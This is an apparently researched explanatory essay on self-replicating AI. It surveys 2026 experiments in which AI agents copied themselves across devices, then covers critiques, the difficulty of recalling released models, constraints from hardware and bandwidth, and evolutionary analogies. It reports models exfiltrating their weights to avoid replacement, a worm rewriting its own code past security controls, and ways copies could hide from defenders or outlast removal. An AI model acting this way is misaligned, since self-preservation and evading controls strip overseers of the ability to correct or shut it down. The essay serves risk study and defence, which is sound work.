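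In one hardware test, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the model they wanted to run, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so they split it and ran a small piece on each box. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a short word or part of one (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). At that speed, a 750-word page would take about three quarters of an hour, and an agent may have to write many pages to complete one task.

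In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Ordinary malware carries instructions only for the devices its author had in mind, so a program that can work out how to run on other devices could spread to many more of them.

The last test combined the steps. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm on one of them. They told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, it reached seven in the fifth trial, and the model it installed was a separate one with 8 billion parameters.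 If so, GLM-5.2, like Palisade's closed models, spread a model less capable than itself.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the success rate for setting up a model on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The improvement came from the notes, so a self-copying AI could get better at spreading even if its weights never changed.

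Zhou and Freeman then projected, based on how fast small models had been improving, that these models would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 and that "small weight-based replicators" might be possible soon after. The projection assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. It also concerns a simplified test, so a small model that reached GLM-5.2's level might still be unable to spread through real homes.

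Speed and memory would also limit it. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap household computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as the television boxes. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, but it passed only six of eight simple checks. When Saxton listed three devices it could control and asked for one that was not on the list, it tried to switch that device on anyway. A version with 4 billion parameters did not fit in the memory left over from the computer's normal work. This was one evening's test on one device, but it illustrates the tradeoff on such hardware. A model small enough to run quickly is unreliable, while a more capable one has to be spread across many devices and becomes extremely slow. That slowness is one reason to expect a doubling time of days rather than minutes.

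### What security experts object to

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, criticized Anthropic's study. According to Nolan, he complained that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread, and that they had left the target machines without password protection. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it had still failed to demonstrate the claim in its headline. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, similarly thought that Palisade's test environments were less secure than real ones.

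The researchers mostly concede the facts. Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound because of the missing password, and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Air and colleagues say that real servers would have several layers of defence and would rarely store login details where their agents found them. The disagreement is about how much these limitations matter, which varies between experiments.

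| Experiment | Did the system install its own model? | Did it have to break in? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | Yes | Yes, through one planted flaw | 33% of runs without a refusal |
| Air and colleagues, closed models | No, it installed Qwen | Yes, through one planted flaw | 81% of runs without a refusal |
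| Guan and colleagues | Yes, where the machine could run it | Yes, with planted flaws on every machine | 62% of machines in an average week |
| Zhou and Freeman | Apparently not | No, access was open | All eight devices in four of five trials |

Leaving access open is more realistic for cheap household devices than it would be for a company's servers. The Chinese report on Anthropic's study mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that used no AI and infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand television boxes and cheap routers. The new part of Anthropic's test came after the AI had access, when it had to get a model working on the device.

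Air and colleagues defend their planted flaws in much the same way. They say that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other work shows AI getting better at the break-in itself. The flaws in the Toronto network were realistic too, and included the one WannaCry had used, but having one on every machine was not realistic. If only one machine in twenty had a flaw the worm could use, the worm would waste most of its time on the others, and its rate of spread might fall to about a twentieth of what Guan and colleagues measured. At that rate it would double every 25 days instead of every 30 hours, which would give even slow defenders a chance.

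Kurtzer's point about explicit instructions is a good objection to citing these experiments as evidence that AI wants to escape, but it is not a reason to worry less about someone releasing an AI worm on purpose, since that person would supply the instructions.

The most serious weakness of the experiments is that they had no defenders. They give some idea of how fast copies multiply when the targets are easy (β), but not of how fast people would find and remove them (δ). Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and programs scanning the network as signs defenders could look for. However, they add that companies working with AI move large models around all the time, and that the agents in their experiments used no fixed method of transfer.

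### A review that calls the evidence speculative

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. They rated most of the properties "weakly plausible", but autonomous replication "speculative" because the evidence conflicted.

The review came out in October 2026, but its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it does not assess any of the experiments from 2026. Its rating for autonomous replication is based on only two studies. It counts the 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't.

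Uuk and colleagues grade how good the evidence is and which way it points. They don't estimate probabilities, so the rating also doesn't mean that replication is unlikely. Under their rules, one weak study on each side produces the label "speculative". The two studies' findings can both be true, though, because Pan's team tested whether models could install themselves when they already had access, while Black and colleagues tested a wider set of skills and found gaps.

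If Uuk and colleagues applied the same rules to the 2026 experiments, the rating would probably rise to "weakly plausible", because most of the evidence would then point the same way. It would be unlikely to go higher, because they gave no study in the review full marks for resembling real use, and the 2026 experiments would lose marks there too, for the reasons Kurtzer and O'Reilly give.

Some of this weakness may be permanent. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. The only completely realistic test of whether an AI worm can spread across the internet would be to release one. Even tests that are meant to be isolated can go wrong. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding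 left the test environments connected, so the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. We should therefore expect to lack strong evidence whether or not AI systems could spread in the real world, and that lack should count for less than it would in a field where people could run the experiment.

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally required stricter safeguards if a model could replicate autonomously, but that the 2026 version no longer lists this ability as a threshold. OpenAI moved it to a category of abilities that the company studies but no longer delays releases over. Both changes came while AI systems' measured ability to replicate was rising.

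### Would an AI do it without being told?

Carlsmith's argument depends on an AI that spreads because spreading serves its own goals. The three experiments of 2026 measured only whether AI systems could spread, not whether they were inclined to.

Air and colleagues summarise several studies of whether models are inclined to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a group of machines and placed them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves. Running extra copies is a normal way to cope with heavy demand on such a system, so a model that makes too many may be misjudging what its job allows rather than trying to escape.

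Other studies come closer to what Carlsmith has in mind. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that some leading models tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In later tests where it had the opportunity, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

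The size of that difference suggests that the model was responding to a threat to its goals, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But Uuk and colleagues list reasons for caution. The researchers set up the threat deliberately and made it obvious, and related behaviour became much rarer when they removed the explicit information about it. The model may also have been playing a part suggested by the documents. Both this experiment and Meinke's involved an artificial crisis, and neither measures how often a model would act this way in ordinary use.

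AISI found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as models' scores for the ability rose from 5% to 60%. This is the best evidence against the idea that models automatically become inclined to self-replicate as they become able to. But a behaviour too rare to appear in the tests could still occur among millions of users. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without an attempt would show only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

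The Toronto worm fits neither description neatly. Its makers told it to spread, but they did not tell it to rewrite its own code to get past security controls. It apparently did so because the controls blocked its task. Developers are training agents to complete increasingly long tasks without help. Air and colleagues expect this training to favour agents that keep themselves running and gain more resources, since those agents finish more tasks. If they are right, an AI might start copying itself to complete an ordinary assignment, even if nobody had given it a desire to survive. This is still a prediction, with the Toronto worm as one suggestive case.

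A leading closed model that tried to spread would face obstacles that Palisade's agents did not. It would have to get its weights past its developer's security and then find hardware powerful enough to run them. It might instead install a smaller open model, as Opus 4.6 did on request, but then it would rely on a weaker system with different training to pursue its goals.

A person who wants to release an AI worm faces fewer obstacles. Anyone can download the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests, along with the harnesses they used. The smaller models run on a chip that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent, and the person can tell the models to spread.

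## What would make a released AI impossible to recall?

How hard it is to recall an AI system depends on who holds the weights and whether the copies need people to keep them running.

### Four degrees of irreversibility

A system is easiest to recall when it runs only on its developer's computers and customers use it over the internet. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an American export-control order to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Although the order did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, and announced this the same day (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). An agent that used either model for its reasoning would have stopped working too, unless it could switch to another model.

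Disabling a model does not destroy it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. Training a model puts copies of its weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted them all. Barnett therefore considers even developing a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. Recall is less demanding, because a developer can stop its own model without having to prove it to anyone.

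Published weights are harder to recall, because the developer can take down its own download page but not the copies other people have. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight models that starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. The link for LLaMA leads to a copy on an account that isn't Meta's.

But a file of weights does nothing by itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if it includes the weights, the application code and the runtime environment (the software needed to run the model). Somebody has to put these together, find a machine and start the program. If a published model proved dangerous, governments could order websites and cloud companies to drop it, and many users would comply or would already have switched to a newer model. Some copies would survive, but far fewer would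 be running. Governments could also forbid publication. The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

Stolen weights start out with fewer holders than openly released ones, and those holders have good reason to hide them. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop a small group from passing weights on, but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that the group had not already done so.

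AI software that starts its own copies can replace the ones people remove. A ban or a loss of interest reduces the use of a published model, but it does not stop software that copies itself. Air and colleagues write that once an agent starts replicating beyond the machines it was launched on, "there is no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that nobody has the power to enforce a shutdown across all the organisations whose systems such agents might use. A company might also believe it had retired its agents while copies of them kept running elsewhere.

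Barnett rates published, stolen and self-running models the same, as "almost impossible" to reverse. That is reasonable if the question is whether any copies would survive, but it hides a large difference in what people could still do about them. The situations can also combine, since anyone with published or stolen weights could use them to start a self-running population. Even if every running copy of an open-weight model were then removed, someone could start again from the same file, so defenders might have to keep stopping new outbreaks without ever completing the recall.

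### How much memory does a copy need?

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. Users can round them to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values for each weight and makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 gigabytes. Its software and the text it is working on also take up space, so an agent would probably need about 20 gigabytes in total.

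| Model | Memory for weights | Hardware that could hold it | Time to send at 20 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | 27 minutes |
| 30 billion parameters, 4 bits | 15 GB | A PC with 32 GB of memory, or a 24 GB graphics card | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 30 billion parameters, 16 bits | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU | 6 hours 40 minutes |
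| Largest open models | About 1,000 GB | At least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each | 4.6 days |

A computer with enough memory to hold a model may still run it too slowly to be useful. For each token a conventional model writes, the computer has to read all the model's weights from memory. A high-end graphics card can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so the 15-gigabyte model could write at most about 65 tokens a second. A desktop computer without such a card might read 50 gigabytes a second, which limits the model to about three tokens a second. Some models run faster because they use only part of their weights for each token.

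The world has about two billion computers, according to a 2019 estimate that GovAI cites. If, for illustration, one in ten had 20 gigabytes of memory to spare, there would be 200 million possible hosts. The insurance market Lloyd's has imagined severe worm attacks that infect 1.5% to 3.6% of all computers. An AI that reached 3% of the possible hosts would have six million copies. If only one computer in a hundred had enough memory, the same infection rate would produce 600,000 copies, which is still far too many for any single organisation to remove.

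A one-terabyte model would have far fewer places to run. It would need thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, which in practice would mean two servers with eight each. At one or two dollars an hour per GPU, the servers would cost roughly $400 to $800 a day, so their owner would have a strong reason to check what they were doing. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A small number of companies could therefore search most of the machines able to run such a model, and cut off power and network connections to any that were running it.

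Barnett expects this advantage to shrink as companies sell more AI chips to small buyers and smugglers hide others. Governments could slow the trend by requiring chips to report their location and by encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. Both measures would also burden people who have done nothing wrong, by giving chip makers and cloud companies more control over who can use AI.

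A larger model would be better at breaking into new machines than a small one, but it would have fewer places to hide, because frontier models depend on hardware that a few companies control. A mixed population, like the Toronto worm, partly avoids this tradeoff by having copies on weak machines send their questions to copies on powerful ones. But defenders could then disable many copies by finding the few machines that do the reasoning. Asking an AI company to cancel an account would not have stopped the worm, which did not use any company's online service, as Clark notes in *Import AI 467*.

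### Stealing machines

To get millions of hosts without paying for them, an AI would have to break into them. John Halstead and Luca Righetti studied how hard this is in a 2026 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They estimated how much damage worms would do if AI helped people write them. They considered only worms that destroy or encrypt data and cannot rewrite their own code after release. Their damage estimates therefore do not cover self-running AI, but the main obstacle they identify would apply to it too.

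That obstacle is getting an "elite exploit", one that can take over more than ten million systems without any action by their users. Halstead and Righetti put the market price of one at around $10 million. Until 2005, lone hackers regularly launched worms that infected huge numbers of computers. Microsoft and others responded with better email filters and regular patches. Since 2009, the only major worms in the dataset Halstead and Righetti use are WannaCry and NotPetya. NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread around the world. Both worms appeared in 2017, within two months of a leak of elite exploits from the US National Security Agency.

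Halstead and Righetti compared two scenarios. In one, AI improves no further. In the other, anyone can download a model that enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, so the model would enable 2,500 to 25,000 people to do this.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at about 12% in the first scenario and 41% in the second. The median superforecaster put it at 5% and 15%. Halstead and Righetti's own risk model, which multiplies attackers' ability and willingness by the likely damage, suggests that the first major attack would add $1 billion to $10 billion of expected damage a year.

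These numbers are rough. Only 21 people took part in the main round, eight of them experts. Respondents also estimated that worms would cause $10 billion to $15 billion of damage a year in total even if AI did not improve, which Halstead and Righetti find implausible because the historical average is about $1 billion. The agreement that elite exploits are the bottleneck is more informative than any of the dollar figures.

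AI has become much better at developing exploits since the survey. Anthropic gave two of its models the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos, which the company previewed in April 2026, produced 181. Halstead and Righetti have not found an exploit by Mythos that meets all their criteria, but they cannot rule out that an open version without safeguards would create their second scenario. The median expert had expected that scenario in 2031.

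Respondents to the survey also generally thought that publishing such a model's weights without safeguards was riskier than keeping the model closed or giving selected defenders four months with it before publication. They disagreed widely about how much difference the release method would make, and some argued that publishing the weights later would cancel most of the benefit of the defenders' head start.

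Four months may be enough to protect many machines. Halstead and Righetti think users install 90% of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months, though defenders would first have to find the flaws and write the patches. They are unsure whether AI would make worms more or less of a threat overall, because in the longer term software companies could use the same AI to remove flaws before selling their products. They conclude that AI companies should test for this ability and consider safeguards if they find it.

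A developer that keeps its best model closed may only delay public access to similar capabilities. Mozilla reports that open models trail closed ones by about four months on a general measure of capability. If the same lag applied to exploit development, defenders would have about four months before attackers could download a comparable model.

### Renting machines

An AI that cannot steal enough machines might pay for them. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank agents by how far they can support themselves. At the first level, a person supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can stop it by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent earns enough to pay its own costs, but its host can still shut it down. At the third, it rents new machines and starts copies of itself on them. At the fourth, it can also change its methods when conditions change.

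Recall becomes difficult at the third level. Qu and colleagues write that the population persists if agents start new copies faster than people take them down, which is equivalent to a reproduction number above 1. Cloud companies can affect both rates by checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts.

To support itself, an agent has to earn at least as much as it spends on its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. At that price, the agent's earnings would barely cover one copy of itself. A thousand copies probably wouldn't earn a thousand times as much from blog posts, because they would compete for the same readers.

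The agents that Qu and colleagues discuss could not do most better-paid work. In the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, one leading agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. An agent might also earn more from crime than from honest work. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for its income could drift into fraud even if its developer did not intend it.

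An agent with no legal identity would have trouble using a bank, but it could use cryptocurrency instead. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money, and nobody can disable the wallet itself. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes agents that run inside sealed hardware, so that even the person who deployed them cannot read their keys. However, the owner of the hardware can still unplug it.

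The agent also has to spend its money somewhere. Some companies already accept cryptocurrency for computing power and access to models, and governments could require them to check who is buying. Police could seize funds when they pass through an exchange that follows the law. Qu and colleagues think such controls would affect how common these agents are but would not eliminate them, because some providers would not cooperate. This seems right, but how common they are matters a great deal, because a few agents on obscure servers would be much less dangerous than millions.

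Running out of money might not stop an AI permanently either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that if an agent's code is stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can erase, the code survives when the agent runs out of money, and anyone can revive the agent with a small payment. Some people might want to revive it. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which each copy sends part of its profits to its developer, who would then have a reason to keep the population going. But if the developer and all the copies share one wallet, the developer can empty it so that the copies can't pay for servers.

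Early versions of such agents exist. On Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to raise money and create successors. Some lines of descent have died out. Qu and colleagues note that most projects of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, so one change in a platform's rules could end them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents", but none of these examples shows that one exists.

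### Keeping the copies running

An AI running on hijacked computers would use electricity that the owners pay for. A graphics card drawing 300 watts all day uses about seven kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly a dollar. A household might notice the noise or the bill and switch the computer off. Six million such cards would use 1.8 gigawatts, about as much as two large power stations produce, but they would be spread so widely that an electricity company could not cut them off without cutting off their owners too.

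Bandwidth is a tighter limit. Sending the 15-gigabyte model from a home connection would take well over an hour, and an internet provider could look for machines that repeatedly sent files of that size. Each new host could instead download an open model from a public website, which would be faster but would let the website's operator block the download. Downloads of this size are common, though, so providers would have to pick out a few suspicious ones from many ordinary downloads.

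Machines also break, and their owners replace them. Conficker infections fell by 37% a year once the worm had stopped spreading, so an infection lasted a little over two years on average. If people removed an AI no faster than that, each copy would need to make only about one new copy every two years to keep the population steady. People would probably remove a copy that used most of a computer's memory sooner, because it would be easier to notice than Conficker. Even so, an AI that had already spread would need far less skill to maintain its population than it had needed to spread.

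To be impossible to recall, a released AI needs to keep working without help. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents perform long tasks, set out a threat model for "rogue replication" in 2024. Barnett draws on METR's work to describe the abilities involved: acquiring computing power, copying weights to new servers, and adapting to obstacles such as attempts to shut it down. Barnett adds that a system with all of these abilities could spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

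METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks about 2 hours and 17 minutes long. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compared this with an estimated threshold of weeks for autonomous replication and concluded that GPT-5 was well below it.

The gap has since narrowed considerably. According to Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 12 hours. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that task lengths double roughly every four months. At that rate, the best models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about January 2027, and open models would follow about four months later.

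This doesn't mean that a self-sustaining population would appear in 2027. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear solution, and nobody is trying to stop the agent from completing them. Qu and colleagues add that agents build on their earlier mistakes, and that an agent that changes its own code can lose abilities. But a population would survive even if half its copies broke down, as long as the rest replaced them, whereas a company would probably stop using agents that failed half the time.

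### Finding the last copies

If an AI used no central address, defenders could not keep a running count of infected machines, as they did with Conficker. They would have to rely on the machines' owners to notice missing memory, a busy graphics card or unexplained traffic. The AI could make these signs less obvious by working only when the owner was away, but it would then do less work and spread more slowly. It could hide completely only by never running, and then it could not restart itself.

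Forcing copies of the AI to stay mostly inactive would limit the damage even if some survived. This would offer less protection if the AI could do serious harm with a few machines, or if the surviving copies could wait for defenders to lose interest.

Defenders would also need to identify the attacker. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind it. A government that mistook an attack by a self-running AI for one by a foreign country might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to find copies of the AI.

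If ordinary methods failed, the remaining options would be drastic. Barnett cites another RAND study that considered shutting down the global internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might not work, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. They would also disable hospitals, banks and water systems, so a government would have reason to use them only if it expected the AI to do more harm.

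## Where does the comparison with a virus hold, and where does it fail?

Carlsmith compared power-seeking AI with an engineered virus because both could become harder to contain as they spread. That part of the comparison holds, and the same equations describe the spread of both. The comparison is less useful for understanding how copies change, how they hide and why they spread.

| | Biological virus | Ordinary worm | Power-seeking AI |
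|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Frequent small errors | Exact | Exact, but the files are very large |
| Hosts | Cells of particular species | Machines with a particular flaw | Machines it can enter that have enough memory |
| Variation | Random mutation | Whatever its author or other people add | New notes, instructions, tools or training |
| Transmission | Fixed by its biology | Routes its author chose | Any route it can find, including persuading people |
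| Concealment | Can spread before symptoms appear | Tricks its author wrote | Can respond to the people looking for it |
| Defence | Immunity, vaccines, isolation | Patches, filters, clean-up | As for a worm, plus control of chips and defensive AI |
| Purpose | None | Its author's | Its own, if the argument is right |

An AI worm that a person launches, like the Toronto prototype, has many of the abilities in the last column, but its purpose comes from the person.

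### Would released AIs evolve?

Popular accounts often say that released AIs would evolve continuously, as viruses do. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive or multiply better than others. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will meet all three.

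A copied program is normally identical to the original, so offspring resemble their parents but vary very little. Biological viruses vary because copying their genes produces mistakes, whereas a computer can check a copied file against the original and send it again if a single bit is wrong. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because they multiply at different rates but have no source of variation.

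Variation among AI copies would have to come from changes that the AI or a person makes. There are several possibilities:

- **Retraining.** A copy could adjust its own weights, but this takes much more memory than running the model, so few stolen machines could do it.
- **Instructions.** A copy could give the next one a different prompt.
- **Stored notes.** Copies could learn from notes that earlier copies left, as they did in Zhou and Freeman's experiment.
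- **Tools.** The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code when something blocked it.
- **A different model.** A copy could install a newer open-weight model, which would change its abilities most but might also change its goals.

An acquired or designed change can help a copy of an AI system at once and then pass intact to all its descendants. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, made this point in an April 2026 paper. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, while organisms have to wait for useful mutations.

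So released AIs could evolve, but not automatically. If a copy's weights, notes and tools all stayed fixed, it would change as little as the Code Red worm did. Notes and tools also help only as far as the model can use them. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) therefore proposes that regulators assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve.

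Natural selection also depends on the number of generations. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. At Palisade's fastest rate of one replication every 30 minutes, an unbroken line of copies would produce about 1.4 million generations in 80 years, but only about 1,400 in the first month. The longest line in the Toronto experiment was seven generations. In the weeks when people might still stop an outbreak, the copies would probably change more by learning and sharing what they learned than by natural selection.

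### How a crackdown can select for better hiding

Selection can still act quickly if some copies are already harder to find than others. Müller and his co-authors warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever escapes the control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

The model of spread can show how this works. Suppose each copy makes 0.4 new copies a day, and that defenders remove ordinary copies at a rate of 0.5 a day. They remove a better-hidden variant at only half that rate. R is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for ordinary copies, which die out, and 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for hidden ones, which spread. If there are 990 ordinary copies and 10 hidden ones at the start, the total after t days is

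990·e^(−0.1t) + 10·e^(0.15t)

The total number of copies falls from 1,000 to about 310 by day 17, so the defenders seem to be winning. It then rises past 4,000 by day 40, when nearly all are of the hidden kind.

With a gentler response that removed 0.05 of hidden copies and 0.1 of the others a day, hidden copies would have taken about 92 days to become half of the population. The crackdown cuts this to 18 days, but it also leaves far fewer copies than the gentler response, so the faster shift is not a reason for defenders to hold back. They have to bring R below 1 for the copies they are worst at finding. In this example, that would mean removing those copies a little more than 1.6 times as fast.

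### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with AI systems that companies and armies choose to use, rather than with escaped ones. Competition pushes these organisations to adopt whichever agents get the best results. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will sometimes do better. Other organisations then copy the more successful agent. Hendrycks expects that after many rounds of copying, the most influential agents will be good at deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding shutdown, even if nobody intended this.

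Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whatever their motives. Evolution can also produce cooperation, often because those who help others are helped in return. He thinks this reciprocity will protect people only while they have something to offer AI.

Boudry and Friederich reply that natural selection produces selfish creatures when nobody controls who reproduces. Dog breeders control which dogs reproduce, and they have bred many to be obedient and gentle. AI companies likewise decide which models to keep, and their customers mostly want helpful ones. Competition does not have to make a technology more dangerous, and in commercial aviation it has not. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed for aggression.

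Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that developers select AI for intelligence, which affects whether people can control it, whereas farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which did not. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. But chess programs, like AlphaGo, lack the strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument requires, which weakens the example.

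*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genes. That is true, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, as with the poisonous potatoes that Boudry and Friederich mention. But people could throw those potatoes away, so breeding is another example of trial and error with recoverable failures.

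The two sides disagree much less about AI that has already escaped. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs competing and reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. They also point out that intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. The outcome would then depend more on the goals the AIs had when they escaped.

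### What makes AI easier to stop

An AI needs much more from its hosts than a virus or an ordinary worm does, and it leaves traces such as memory use, network traffic and rental payments. Exact copies of an AI also share weaknesses, like crops of a single variety. Hendrycks notes that farmers plant different varieties so that a single disease cannot destroy a whole field.

If the AI runs on an open-weight model, defenders can download the same model and could test thousands of ways to detect, confuse or mislead it on their own machines before using any against the real copies. A method that works on one copy should work on most of the others, though differences in the copies' notes and tools would make it less reliable. Copies could protect themselves by using several different models, but they would then be less predictable to each other and might find it harder to work together.

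Defenders will also have AI. Boudry expects an arms race in which obedient AIs hunt down feral ones, much as antivirus companies have fought malware for decades without a catastrophe. In a comment on his Substack, he calls this history a natural experiment in self-propagating software. It is useful evidence about ordinary malware, which could not think of a new plan when defenders blocked the old one. We don't yet have comparable evidence about AI fighting AI.

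Boudry adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal over time. Similarly, nearly all the altered versions of WannaCry that Sophos analysed were harmless. But an AI's hosts are computers. A copy that damages its computer may lose the machine it runs on, so selection might favour copies that leave computers working. It would favour copies that leave people unharmed only to the extent that those copies depended on people, for example to keep the electricity on. Boudry mentions an exception to his rule, which is that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He attributes this to a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and much less intelligent ones. He thinks an escaped AI would face a more even contest, because it would have to compete with AIs on our side.

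### What makes AI harder to stop

Hendrycks, like Carlsmith, contrasts AI with radiation, which does not spread on purpose. A capable AI could look for another way in as soon as defenders blocked the first. A virus, by contrast, gets past a defence only when a mutation happens to help, and an ordinary computer worm only when somebody releases a new version.

It could also plan ahead, for example by staying quiet until it had many copies, keeping some idle in reserve, or disrupting responders' communications. Defenders could no longer assume that a method that had worked for a week would keep working, or that fewer detected copies meant fewer actual copies. The 2026 experiments had no defenders, so they do not show how well current systems could do any of this.

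Persuasion would give an AI ways to spread that no software patch can block. Ordinary malware already tricks people into opening attachments, but usually with a message somebody wrote in advance. An AI could write to each person individually, answer their questions and pay them to rent a server. Müller and colleagues argue that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems replicate.

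Boudry objects that language models produce only the appearance of deception. When a moth's markings fool a bird, the moth's genes are more likely to survive, but a deployed model gains nothing comparable by fooling someone. He accepts that even the appearance can be worrying. An employee who gives a password to a convincing impostor has the same problem whether the impostor is a selfish agent or a program imitating one. The distinction matters more for predicting whether a system would deceive people on its own initiative.

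Some of these dangers do not require great intelligence. Müller and his co-authors cite rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. They conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched humans at every kind of thinking.

### Would the copies work together?

Bales and colleagues describe strength in numbers as one way AI systems might gain power. Software is easy to copy, so even systems no more capable than people could become powerful together if they cooperated. Copies with identical weights seem likely to cooperate, but this is not guaranteed. They share a goal if they both want a particular task finished, but if each wants to keep itself running, they have only the same kind of goal and may compete for the same machine.

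Biologists use Hamilton's rule to explain when animals evolve to help their relatives. Helping is favoured when

r·b > c

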